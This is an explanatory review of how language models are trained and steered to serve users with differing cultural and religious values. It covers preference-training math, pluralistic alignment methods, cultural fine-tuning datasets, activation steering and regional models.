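The experiment did not test the two more direct remedies, which are to ask the user and to let the user correct the model. Asking gives better evidence than any inference, but it takes time, and people will soon tire of a chatbot that interviews them before suggesting dinner. If p is the probability that the model's guess is right, L is the harm of a wrong guess, and c is the cost of a question, the model should ask when

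(1 − p) × L > c

When the model chooses units of temperature, its guess about the user is very likely to be right and a wrong guess usually does little harm, so it should just answer. When a user wants advice about leaving a marriage, even a small chance of a wrong guess justifies a question, because the possible harm matters more than the model's confidence. A model that asks only when it is unsure will get these cases wrong.

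Asking about the relevant commitment is usually better than asking about identity. "Are there any foods you avoid?" works for an observant Muslim, a vegetarian and a Seventh-day Adventist, without making any of them explain their religion. The model also has to ask everyone, because asking only users with Muslim names would mean assuming their religion, which the question was meant to avoid.

Some people cannot safely answer a model's questions about themselves. A woman may share her phone with the husband she wants to leave, and in several countries leaving Islam is a crime. The model can give such people an answer that holds under different assumptions. For example, it can explain to the woman both how couples in her country reconcile and how they separate, without requiring her to say which she wants.

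A model can state its assumption, for example that the meal should be free of pork, and let the user correct it. This works well for dinner because the mistake is visible and easy to fix. It works badly when the assumption leads the model to leave something out, because the user sees nothing to object to. The effort of correcting the model also falls only on people who differ from their group. A Fatima who eats pork may have to do it in every new conversation.

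A memory feature could spare her the repetition if it stores what she said, such as "eats pork". Storing "secular Muslim" would give the model another label from which to draw conclusions she never mentioned. In a small experiment with GPT-5.1, Zhong and colleagues added notes on people's values, drawn from the survey, to their profiles as if the notes were memories. The share of people pulled towards their groups rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The notes reflected the same demographic patterns as the profiles, so the result may not apply to notes from real conversations. But it is a reason to let users see what a model has stored about them, correct facts and delete labels.

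## Why does training on human preferences favour the majority?

Asking users what they value helps only if the model can give an answer that suits them, and preference training can push a model towards giving everyone the same answer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Answer A offers secular comfort, such as a reminder that healing takes time, while Answer B draws on the user's faith to comfort them.

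Suppose Group 1 supplies 80% of the raters and prefers A by 70 to 30, while Group 2 supplies the other 20% and prefers B by 80 to 20. (These percentages are invented.) If the developer pools the choices without recording who made them, the share that favours A is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

### From choices to a score

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers usually fit the scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

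P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean that raters split evenly, and a larger gap means that they choose the higher-scoring answer more often. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely, which means minimising

loss = −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

The loss is lowest when P is 0.6. Putting this into the formula gives a gap of

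r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405

Neither group has this preference. Group 1's choices alone would produce a gap of 0.847 in favour of A, and Group 2's a gap of 1.386 in favour of B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the reward model as representing a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how poorly such a reward model can predict a small group's preferences. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training.) They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 72% of the larger group's choices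 but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

### From a score to a model

The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Let p be how often the model gives A, and suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. Training maximises

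p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B − λ [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. The expression in square brackets is zero when p is 0.5 and grows as p moves away from it. At the maximum, the slope with respect to p is zero:

(r_A − r_B) − λ ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0

Since the gap is ln(1.5), the odds of A are

p / (1 − p) = e^(0.405/λ) = 1.5^(1/λ)

With a penalty weight of 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which the less popular answer disappears, "preference collapse".

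A weight of 1 would preserve the split, but it would also preserve answers that the developer wants to remove. If 95% of raters rejected a dangerous answer, the model would still give it 5% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it would almost never do so. That low weight makes the model reliably safe, but in this example it also makes the model give the secular answer almost every time, because the reward model cannot distinguish a dangerous answer from an unpopular one.

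The result also depends on the starting model, as Christian and colleagues' formula implies. If that model gave A only 1% of the time, training with a weight of 0.1 would raise this to about 37%, and most users would still get B.

### What each group gets

One simple measure of a group's welfare is its expected approval, the chance that a member gets the answer they prefer. For Group 1 this is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), and for Group 2 it is 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p). The table compares standard training with two alternatives.

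| Method | How often the model gives A | Group 1 approval | Group 2 approval | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, penalty weight 0.1 | 98% | 69% | 21% | 60% |
| Standard, penalty weight 1 | 60% | 54% | 44% | 52% |
| Maximise the worse-off group's approval | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Adapt to each group | Always to Group 1, never to Group 2 | 70% | 80% | 72% |

Whether Group 2's 21% is a fault depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have some authority over how the model behaves. If raters are checking whether a medicine dose is correct, the dissenters have probably made a mistake, and averaging removes it. If they are choosing how a model should comfort the bereaved, the dissenters may disagree because they are religious, and a developer who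 discards them as outliers is treating a difference in values as an error.

### More than two answers

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and raters who see every pair equally often, the standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other answers. The model therefore gives the majority's favourite the higher score when there are only two answers, but that favourite can lose when there are three or more.

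Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer X to Y, but Y scores highest because nobody ranks it last. If the developer had left out Z, X would have won. Including even an answer that nobody ranks first can therefore change which answer wins.

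Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives them a reason to do so. If the 60% pretend to prefer Z to Y, Y's count falls to 40% and X wins.

### How much people care

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most users then have a little less to read, but a poor student who doesn't hear about the grant may miss the chance to go to college.

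To put numbers on this, suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who are poor and costs the others 1 point each. Its average value is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

Mentioning the grant is better on average, yet it loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always rank answers correctly by their average value from comparisons like these, however many it gets. The ranking is correct if raters' differences are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. Religious disagreement fits that condition poorly, because people differ much more about some answers than others.

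*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that comparisons don't show why a rater chose an answer, or whether the rater was thinking of their own taste or the public good. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what pooled preferences measure when several answers are acceptable. A Group 2 rater who chooses B produces the same data whether they think A is nearly as good or find it cold and insulting.

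Giving more weight to strong feelings is not always an improvement. Some people feel very strongly, for example, that daughters should obey their fathers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. One version of the method detected this conflict. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. Another version, which judged each answer by a pessimistic estimate of its score, preferred the harmful response for 13% of prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, compared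 with 25% for a standard reward model.

The pessimistic estimate works well there because an answer that some raters consider harmful is usually one to avoid. On moral questions, it could penalise any answer that part of the public strongly dislikes, so both A and B might score lower than a bland answer that comforts nobody.

### How bad can the average get?

Standard training can leave minorities worse off, and Gölz and colleagues show that it isn't guaranteed to serve users well on average either. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average benefit they could have had.

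Their analysis assumes that each person gives each answer a value between 0 and 1, and chooses between answers according to a Bradley–Terry formula based on their own values. A number s sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. When s is 5, someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the one they prefer 99% of the time, but someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 does so only 62% of the time.

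Now suppose a fifth of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining four-fifths value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The first answer's share of wins against any other is

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50

The other answers also tie with one another, so nothing in the pooled data distinguishes the first answer, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. A method that must guess among many answers will almost always miss it, so users will get about 40% of the benefit they could have had.

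Gölz and colleagues generalise this into a limit. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For s = 5 this is about 2.5. An alternative called Nash learning achieves the limit by looking for the mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. When s is large, standard training's distortion is at least about twice the limit, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in s. This happens when raters mostly judge answers against one that the model can hardly ever give. The reward model then fits those comparisons well, but as a result fits the comparisons that matter less well.

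These are worst cases in a simplified model of choice, not measurements of any product. A good average also does not ensure a good result for Group 2. Without a penalty, Nash learning would always give the grieving user answer A, because A wins 60% of the vote, even though Group 2's approval would be 20%.

### Protecting the worse-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues drop the average and maximise the welfare of whichever group is worst off. In the grief example, raising p helps Group 1 and hurts Group 2, so the best choice is where their approval is equal:

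0.3 + 0.4p = 0.8 − 0.6p, so p = 0.5

Both groups then have 50% approval. Compared with standard training at the low penalty weight, Group 2 gains 29 percentage points and Group 1 loses 19. Because Group 1 is larger, about 15 in every 100 users lose the answer they prefer and only 6 gain it. Chance also decides which answer each user gets, which is the weakness of distributional pluralism.

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the approach with a proof that a single reward model must fall short for distinctive minorities. The gap between what a group gets and the best it could get is at least

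K × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of other groups, and K depends on the model and the penalty. The guaranteed gap grows as the group gets smaller or more distinctive.

Their method does not require information about which group each rater belongs to. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated raters from two groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The method then trains the language model, at each step improving the result for the group that is doing worst.

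In one experiment, 80% of the preference data rewarded cheerful film reviews and 20% rewarded short ones. Standard training made GPT-2 write cheerful reviews that were too long, while the new method made the reviews both cheerful and short. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 compared trained models with the original Tulu2-7B, judging on behalf of each of two groups. When the first group had ten times as many raters as the second, the standard model won 55% of comparisons for the first group and 45% for the second. The new method, which had a balanced set of raters, won 57.5% and 60%. Part of its advantage comes from the balance, since standard training on balanced data won 56% and 52%.

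A review can easily be both cheerful and short, so nobody had to give anything up, but secular and religious comfort conflict much more directly. The method also favours whichever group is hardest to please, even if it is tiny or wants something indefensible. If one group of raters approved only of answers that help a family force a daughter into marriage, maximising the lowest approval would move the model towards those answers. A developer would have to rule out such answers before training, using a minimum standard that the raters can't change.

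### A different answer for each group

Adapting to each group avoids the trade-off between them. If the model always gives A to Group 1 and B to Group 2, approval is 70% and 80%. But 28 in every 100 users still get the answer they like less, and these dissenters within each group can be worse off than before. A religious member of Group 1 had an even chance of getting B under the 50–50 mix, and a secular member of Group 2 got A 98% of the time under standard training. Now neither ever gets the answer they prefer.

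Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for overlapping groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. A user may be young, Muslim and Nigerian, and each description suggests a different mix of answers. Training separately for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K training problems, with very little data for each. Their method instead keeps one mix of answers per group, blends the mixes for the groups a user belongs to, and updates all of them after each comparison. It guarantees every group the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. Small groups need more data in total, because fewer of the sampled users belong to them.

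The researchers tested the new method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups such as coffee experts and people with children. The worst-served group had an average distortion (lower is better) of 1.28 under Nash learning, 1.12 when coffees were served at random, and 1.08 under the new method. Training for the whole population raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than random service did.

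Most people feel less strongly about coffee than about faith. The method also requires knowing which groups a user belongs to. Its guarantee is relative to the best single mix for each group, so it is strong only when the group's members largely agree. In the grief example, 30% of Group 1 disagree with the rest of the group.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning individuals' preferences instead, partly because people can be in the minority in several ways at once. Suppose people split 60–40 on each of how formal, detailed and direct an answer should be, and these preferences are unrelated. Only about 22% (0.6³) are in the majority on all three. A model that always follows the majority would disappoint the other 78% on at least one.

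### Answers that raters never see

These methods can only account for disagreement that appears in the data. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to record more of it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Many of the conversations were about controversial subjects or personal values. Participants saw up to four models' answers to their first message and rated each on a sliding scale, which captures some of the strength of feeling that comparisons miss. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

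Kirk and colleagues used the data to test what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew samples of Americans, found the model each sample rated highest, and checked how other groups had rated it. When a sample was all men, people who were not men tended to be worse off. Samples of 100 White people chose models that seemed slightly better for the population as a whole than those chosen by representative samples, but worse for people who were not White, which an average across the population would have hidden. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when participants saw it alongside others.

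PRISM's raters could choose only among answers that models happened to write, a less obvious weakness that Zhang, Milli and colleagues identified. Suppose a model offers religious comfort in 5% of its answers. The chance that four independent answers are all secular is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. When that happens, raters in Group 2 have to choose on style or length, and their preference for B is not recorded. Recruiting more of them would not help much. Bhatia and colleagues encountered the same lack of contrast in standard preference data in their training experiments.

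To measure the problem, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday requests in a local language, such as for travel or writing help, and chose among four answers to each: an ordinary one from Llama 3.3, a balanced one, and two that expressed opposite values. For most requests, the opposite values were traditional versus secular, or concern for security versus self-expression.

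In every country, people's choices averaged near the balanced position but varied widely around it. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. The main analysis excludes cases where people chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it may understate how many were content with existing model answers.

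Asking one model to write four answers together and to "represent diverse values" reliably widened the range of values, but making the models' word choices more random did not. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call the first method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer that stressed security from 30% to 53%.

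They then tested whether models could learn from the wider choice. They had GPT-4o pick the answers to PRISM's questions that best fitted a given value, such as tradition, and trained two Llama models on its picks. When GPT-4o picked from PRISM's original answers, written by 21 models, it judged that the trained models expressed the value better than the untrained ones only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. When it picked from the new sets, all written by one model, the figure was about 70% to 90%. Because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, the experiment shows that models can learn these values from such data, but not that religious or traditional users would like the resulting models.

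The team used the new sampling to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English, versus 1% in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Raters also explained 44% of their choices, which partly answers the complaint that comparisons leave out people's reasons.

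The alternatives are still a model's idea of what people with other values would say. Wang and colleagues found that models often describe groups as outsiders see them, so a religious rater may have to choose between a secular answer and a caricature of a religious one. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) also object in *PLURAL* that PRISM and Community Alignment mostly record preferences about general chatbot answers and don't isolate the values behind them.

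Even with better data, developers must choose how to combine the preferences it reveals. A developer who fitted a single reward model to Community Alignment would still be averaging those preferences, and with a low penalty weight, a 60–40 split in preferences would still become a 98–2 split in responses. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, developers had not applied voting-based or pluralistic methods to widely available models by June 2026.

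## Can a model be trained or steered to follow a particular culture's values?

Preference training that pools everyone's choices tends to serve the majority. A developer can instead adapt a model to one culture at a time by changing its training data, combining it with smaller models, altering its internal state as it runs, or building a separate model for a region.

Whether training or steering works depends on what the model is supposed to do. Suppose a woman in Jordan asks whether she should stand for her local council, in a country where many people think men make better political leaders. A model that has adopted that view may discourage her, while one that can describe the view without adopting it can warn her what she will face and help her plan a campaign. A test that scores models on agreement with the average Jordanian would favour the first model.

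### Fifty survey questions

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) chose 50 questions from the World Values Survey on subjects such as religion, migration and security. They treated nine languages as nine cultures and gave each culture one answer per question. They averaged responses from Jordan and Iraq for Arabic, and from Mexico and Argentina for Spanish. The training answer to whether men make better political leaders than women was "strongly agree" for Arabic and "disagree" for English.

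Training on only 50 examples helped some tasks and harmed others, so the team had GPT-4 reword the questions and swap in synonyms while keeping the answers the same. A filter removed rewordings whose meaning had changed too much, but it missed some, such as one that changed making "my parents proud" to bringing "vanity to my parents". Performance was best with 500 extra examples and fell with 1,000. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the resulting data cost $6 per culture.

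The adapted models scored 8.1% higher on average than the original GPT-3.5 and 9.5% higher than Gemini Pro, and did about as well as GPT-4. Adding Wikipedia passages about a culture to GPT-3.5's prompt hardly helped. A single model trained on all nine cultures improved by only about 4%, perhaps because the cultures' answers interfered with one another. These tests mostly asked for yes-or-no classifications, such as whether a comment was offensive or a message was spam. That skill is useful for moderation but has little to do with advising someone about a matter such as divorce.

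The team also had GPT-4 write 65 open questions and Gemini Pro judge the answers. The adapted models beat GPT-3.5 in eight of the nine cultures and lost narrowly in Turkish. Their largest lead was in Korean, though no Koreans judged the answers. The classification tests had shown no clear improvement in Korean, so success on one kind of test did not predict success on the other.

The adapted models usually gave a clear opinion, whereas GPT-3.5 had set out several views and urged respect. Li and colleagues count this as an improvement because users get a direct answer. But the direct answer leaves out the range of views that might have helped someone who disagrees with her culture's average. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports a related problem with World Values Survey data, which can make distinct cultures look alike and lacks the context a model needs to apply values in other tasks.

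### From survey answers to dilemmas

Agarwal and colleagues kept individual respondents separate when they built PLURAL, a dataset released in July 2026. They used a survey that combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. They kept the 41 groups of questions about how people should behave or what they should aim for, and dropped 18 about perceptions, such as whether elections are fair, or personal practice, such as attending worship.

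The researchers drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education. They gave a language model one person's background and survey answers at a time, and it generated dilemmas that the person might bring to a chatbot. Each dilemma came with an answer the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. In one, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred answer advises against it. The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98% fitted the person's survey answers. They also noticed some mistakes, including a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

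They then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns preferences from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Training each version used about 18,000 pairs and one graphics processor.

For the main test they switched to GLOBE, a framework that scores societies on nine dimensions using a survey of 17,300 middle managers. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini placed every answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The error for a country is

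error = (1/9) Σ_d |m_d − h_d|

where m_d is the model's average score on dimension d and h_d is the country's. Training cut the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country cut it by at most 6.3%, and even putting the country's GLOBE scores in the prompt did not reliably help. The results for India also suggest that real survey answers make better training material than invented people do:

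| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Error for India | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.304 | – |
| Trained on about 5,000 pairs from invented personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| Trained on 5,000 PLURAL pairs | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| Trained on all the Indian PLURAL pairs | 0.943 | −27.7% |

However, the five trained models ended up very similar to one another. The average distance between two trained models was 0.089, compared with 0.494 between two countries' GLOBE profiles, so the models kept only 18% of the variation between countries. Models trained only on the preferred answers kept up to 30%.

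This changes how one should read the improvement for India. If another country's model is a distance of 0.089 from the Indian one, its error for India can be at most

0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032

That is still far below the original model's 1.304. A model trained on Brazilian or Japanese answers would then achieve at least three-quarters of the Indian model's improvement without training on any Indian answers. The 0.089 is an average, so a particular pair of models could be further apart, but much of what the models learned seems common to all five countries. Scoring each model against the other four countries would show how much of what it learned was specific to its own country.

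In a blind comparison, evaluators in India and Japan judged the PLURAL model's answer more typical of their country's values than the original model's a little over 70% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary use. People also don't always want the typical answer. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society values harmony but that they personally cared more about "individual expression and human diversity".

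### Which questions call for cultural values?

Both projects assume that people's general attitudes reveal what they would want in a particular case. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with Re³Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people with long-standing ties to China, Japan, South Korea or Singapore.

They first had to find questions where cultural values are relevant. They collected candidate questions from real chatbot conversations and earlier datasets, and had GPT-5.2 sort them into four kinds. The examples here are invented.

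| Kind of question | Example | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Too unclear to classify | Should I do it? | No |
| Facts or rules settle it | How much leave does the law allow after a parent's death? | No |
| The user has already made the value choice | Help me tell my aunt politely that I won't lend her money. | No |
| Values have to settle it | Should I lend my aunt money she may never repay? | Yes |

The third kind is easy to get wrong. A model that treats every mention of an aunt as a cue for cultural values may lecture the user about family duty when she only wants a polite message. GPT-5.2 was therefore instructed not to rely on words such as "family" or "respect". Out of 100 human-labelled questions, it put 50 in the last group, 43 of them correctly, and missed 12 others that belonged there.

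GPT-5.2 then searched the web to check that people really face each situation. Several models then answered each question as members of different cultures. The researchers kept a question only if the answers differed in their values and in their conclusions or reasons, and if the question involved a trade-off recognised in established theories of cultural values. Participants made the final choice, answering only questions they rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance in their culture, difference from other cultures, and realism.

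Role-playing models are a weakness in this process because they often oversimplify the groups they imitate. If they wrongly portray Koreans and Japanese as agreeing on a question, the process may drop that question before anyone from either country sees it.

All four groups often chose questions about family, education, work and personal life. Singaporeans chose religion about two percentage points more than average, and Chinese participants chose family just over one point more. Differences can be larger within a topic. For example, the groups chose arts and traditions about equally often but picked different situations within it. A developer who used one list of sensitive topics everywhere could miss these differences within topics.

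For each question, participants ranked the values that mattered, wrote the answer they would recommend, and described what an answer should avoid. They had also filled in a standard values questionnaire, but when two values competed in a concrete case, it predicted which one the person would put first only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants put conformity ahead of self-direction in questions about law and rights, but put self-direction far ahead in questions about personal life choices.

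A language model converted participants' own value rankings into the questionnaire's ten categories, and errors in that step would move the result towards 50%. PLURAL's survey questions are also more specific than this questionnaire's. Even so, the finding is a reason for caution about training data like PLURAL's, in which a language model infers someone's preferred answer to a dilemma from their general attitudes.

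Collecting people's answers is not enough either, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, but the first cared about accuracy and the second about public order. They might disagree about a true report that causes panic, but a model could not learn this from their shared conclusion alone. Ordinary preference data also provides limited information about people's values. Yao and colleagues examined PRISM participants' comments in conversations about values or controversial subjects and found that only 11.4% gave values as a reason for preferring an answer, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

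Asking people for their reasons is expensive. The project paid $15 per participant-hour in China and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including recruitment and management, which is more than it cost to train a CultureLLM model. The project's results also weaken the case for a single target for each culture, because average scores on the values questionnaire differed almost as much between demographic groups within a country (0.306 points) as between countries (0.354 points).

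### One general model and several small ones

Modular Pluralism, which Feng, Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024, pairs a large general model with several small ones instead of training one model to represent everybody. Each small model is fine-tuned on text from a particular community and generates comments on the user's question. The large model then uses these comments differently for each kind of pluralism.

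Suppose the question is whether to move a father into a care home. For Overton pluralism, every community model comments and the large model summarises the range of views. For steerable pluralism, the large model picks the comment that best fits the requested outlook and bases its answer on it. For distributional pluralism, the large model works out how likely it would be to give each answer after reading each comment, then averages the results:

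P(y | x) = Σ_i w_i P(y | x, c_i)

Here c_i is community i's comment on question x, and w_i is that community's weight. If three communities have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their comments lead to "yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the combined probability of "yes" is 0.61.

A developer can add a community by training one more small model, without changing the large one. The design also keeps minority views separate until the last step, whereas pooled training mixes them from the start. But the large model still writes the final answer, so it can soften an unfamiliar view as it summarises or choose the wrong comment. Someone must also decide which communities get a model and how much weight each receives. A small model trained on text about a community may also repeat outsiders' views of it.

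### Changing a model's internal state

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is running. Researchers collect activations from two sets of texts, for example some that favour duty to parents and some that favour personal choice. They subtract the second set's average from the first's to get a direction, v, and add it to the activations, h, during a conversation:

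h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the direction and strength of the steering. A positive α pushes answers towards duty, a negative one pushes them towards personal choice, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The method needs no retraining, and a developer can use a different α for each user. But it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models usually lack.

The steering direction captures every average difference between the two sets of texts, including ones the researchers didn't intend. If the texts about duty mention God more often, a secular Korean who believes in caring for her parents may get religious advice. A convincing cultural test would therefore check whether Koreans of different ages and beliefs think steering improves answers to new dilemmas, and whether answers on other subjects stay the same.

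Strength is hard to measure, because doubling α does not necessarily make an answer twice as dutiful. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure how strongly a text expresses a value. When several models rated texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value 48% of the time. Asking the models which of two texts expressed the value more strongly, and calculating scores from many such comparisons, reduced the rate to 29%. For pairs of texts, the calculation uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used in reward models. The team scores a new answer by ranking it against texts with known scores.

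They used this measure to study steering in ten models. They gave each model a target value and strength to follow, rather than adding a direction to its activations. The models responded unevenly when the target strength went up or down, and when a target combined several values, a strongly set one tended to dominate. A user who cares a great deal about duty and somewhat about independence might therefore get an answer that reflects only duty.

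Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, also predicted survey answers associated with religion more accurately when steered with value profiles, improving from 44.5% to 57.4%. The questions came from polls of Americans, so this is evidence of control over values within one country. It does not show whether the same settings would produce an answer that people in Seoul or Amman recognise as their own.

### Regional models

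A country or company can also build its own model. *ไม่ง้อสหรัฐฯ! เมื่อนานาประเทศทยอยพัฒนา AI Chatbot ขึ้นมาใช้เอง* (2026), a Thai news article from PostToday about national chatbots, presents language support as one of their main attractions. India's Sarvam 105B handles 22 Indian languages, and the Falcon models from the United Arab Emirates handle 18 languages, including Arabic. The number of languages a model handles doesn't show which values it follows when, for example, it advises someone about a marriage.

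Agarwal and colleagues give Nanda, for Hindi, and Jais, for Arabic, as examples of regional models. Their earlier research found that such models are often "fluent but foreign", meaning they handle the local language well but still express American values. One likely reason is that many regional models are adapted from existing ones. Nanda is based on Meta's Llama 3, and a recent version of Singapore's SEA-LION is based on Alibaba's Qwen. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit value leanings from pretraining, which suggests that later training in Hindi or Malay may leave many of the original leanings in place.

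Yao and colleagues included regional models in their comparison, among them LLM-jp-4 from Japan, EXAONE 4.5 from South Korea and SEA-LION. They also tested versions of Qwen3.5 fine-tuned for 22 countries. The models, including the regional and fine-tuned ones, came closer to the participants' values when told which culture or demographic group to represent. So a developer who has built a local model may still need cultural prompting.

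All the models' answers still matched the full group of participants less closely than random samples of those participants did. This is a strict test, because random samples are bound to resemble the group they come from. The pattern of errors is more informative. Simulated answers were generally closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older people, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. They were also closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what participants believed themselves.

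Researchers could test whether local development changes moral behaviour by giving the same dilemmas, in Hindi and English, to Nanda and the version of Llama 3 it was built from. If Nanda writes better Hindi but makes the same recommendations, the extra training has mainly improved its language. If its recommendations differ, Indians from different backgrounds would still have to judge whether they are better.

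### Side effects

Training a model on a culture's values does not seem to make it less capable in general. CultureLLM did as well as GPT-3.5 on most of the reasoning and mathematics tests that Li and colleagues tried. The Brazilian PLURAL model scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 63.2% before training. These tests don't measure whether a model gives women worse advice after training.

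The data from Agarwal and colleagues gives some reason for concern because they deliberately kept respondents' views unchanged. If someone thought bribery was justifiable or that men had more right to a job than women, the pipeline generated answers defending those positions. They leave it to others to decide how to handle such views. A developer who wants a minimum standard would have to remove these examples or counter them with other training, and the model would then match the survey less closely.

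In the GLOBE tests, the trained models' scores on gender equality hardly moved towards the countries' scores. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's existing safety training may have limited the change, since matching some countries more closely could mean endorsing unequal rights to work. If so, part of the remaining error comes from a safeguard, and a method that reduced that error further would score better while treating some users worse. The models also moved further from the countries' scores on humane orientation, GLOBE's measure of how far a society encourages kindness and generosity. The error alone does not show whether their answers became kinder or harsher.

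Training on one group's values can also change how a model treats everyone else, as Zhao and colleagues found with American groups. A company that adapts a model for Jordan should therefore test it with users who don't share the majority's views, including the woman who wants to stand for the council. If people outside Jordan will use the same version, the company should also check that it still gives them sound advice.

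## Which communities are left out, and can participation bring them in?

Every way of adapting a model relies on some record of what people think, such as their writing, survey answers or ratings. If a community hardly appears in these records, even a good method will serve it badly. For example, a Nepali construction worker in Qatar may write little online, and what he does write may be in a mix of Nepali and English that few datasets contain. A survey of Qatar may leave him out because he is not a citizen, and a survey of Nepal will miss him because he is abroad.

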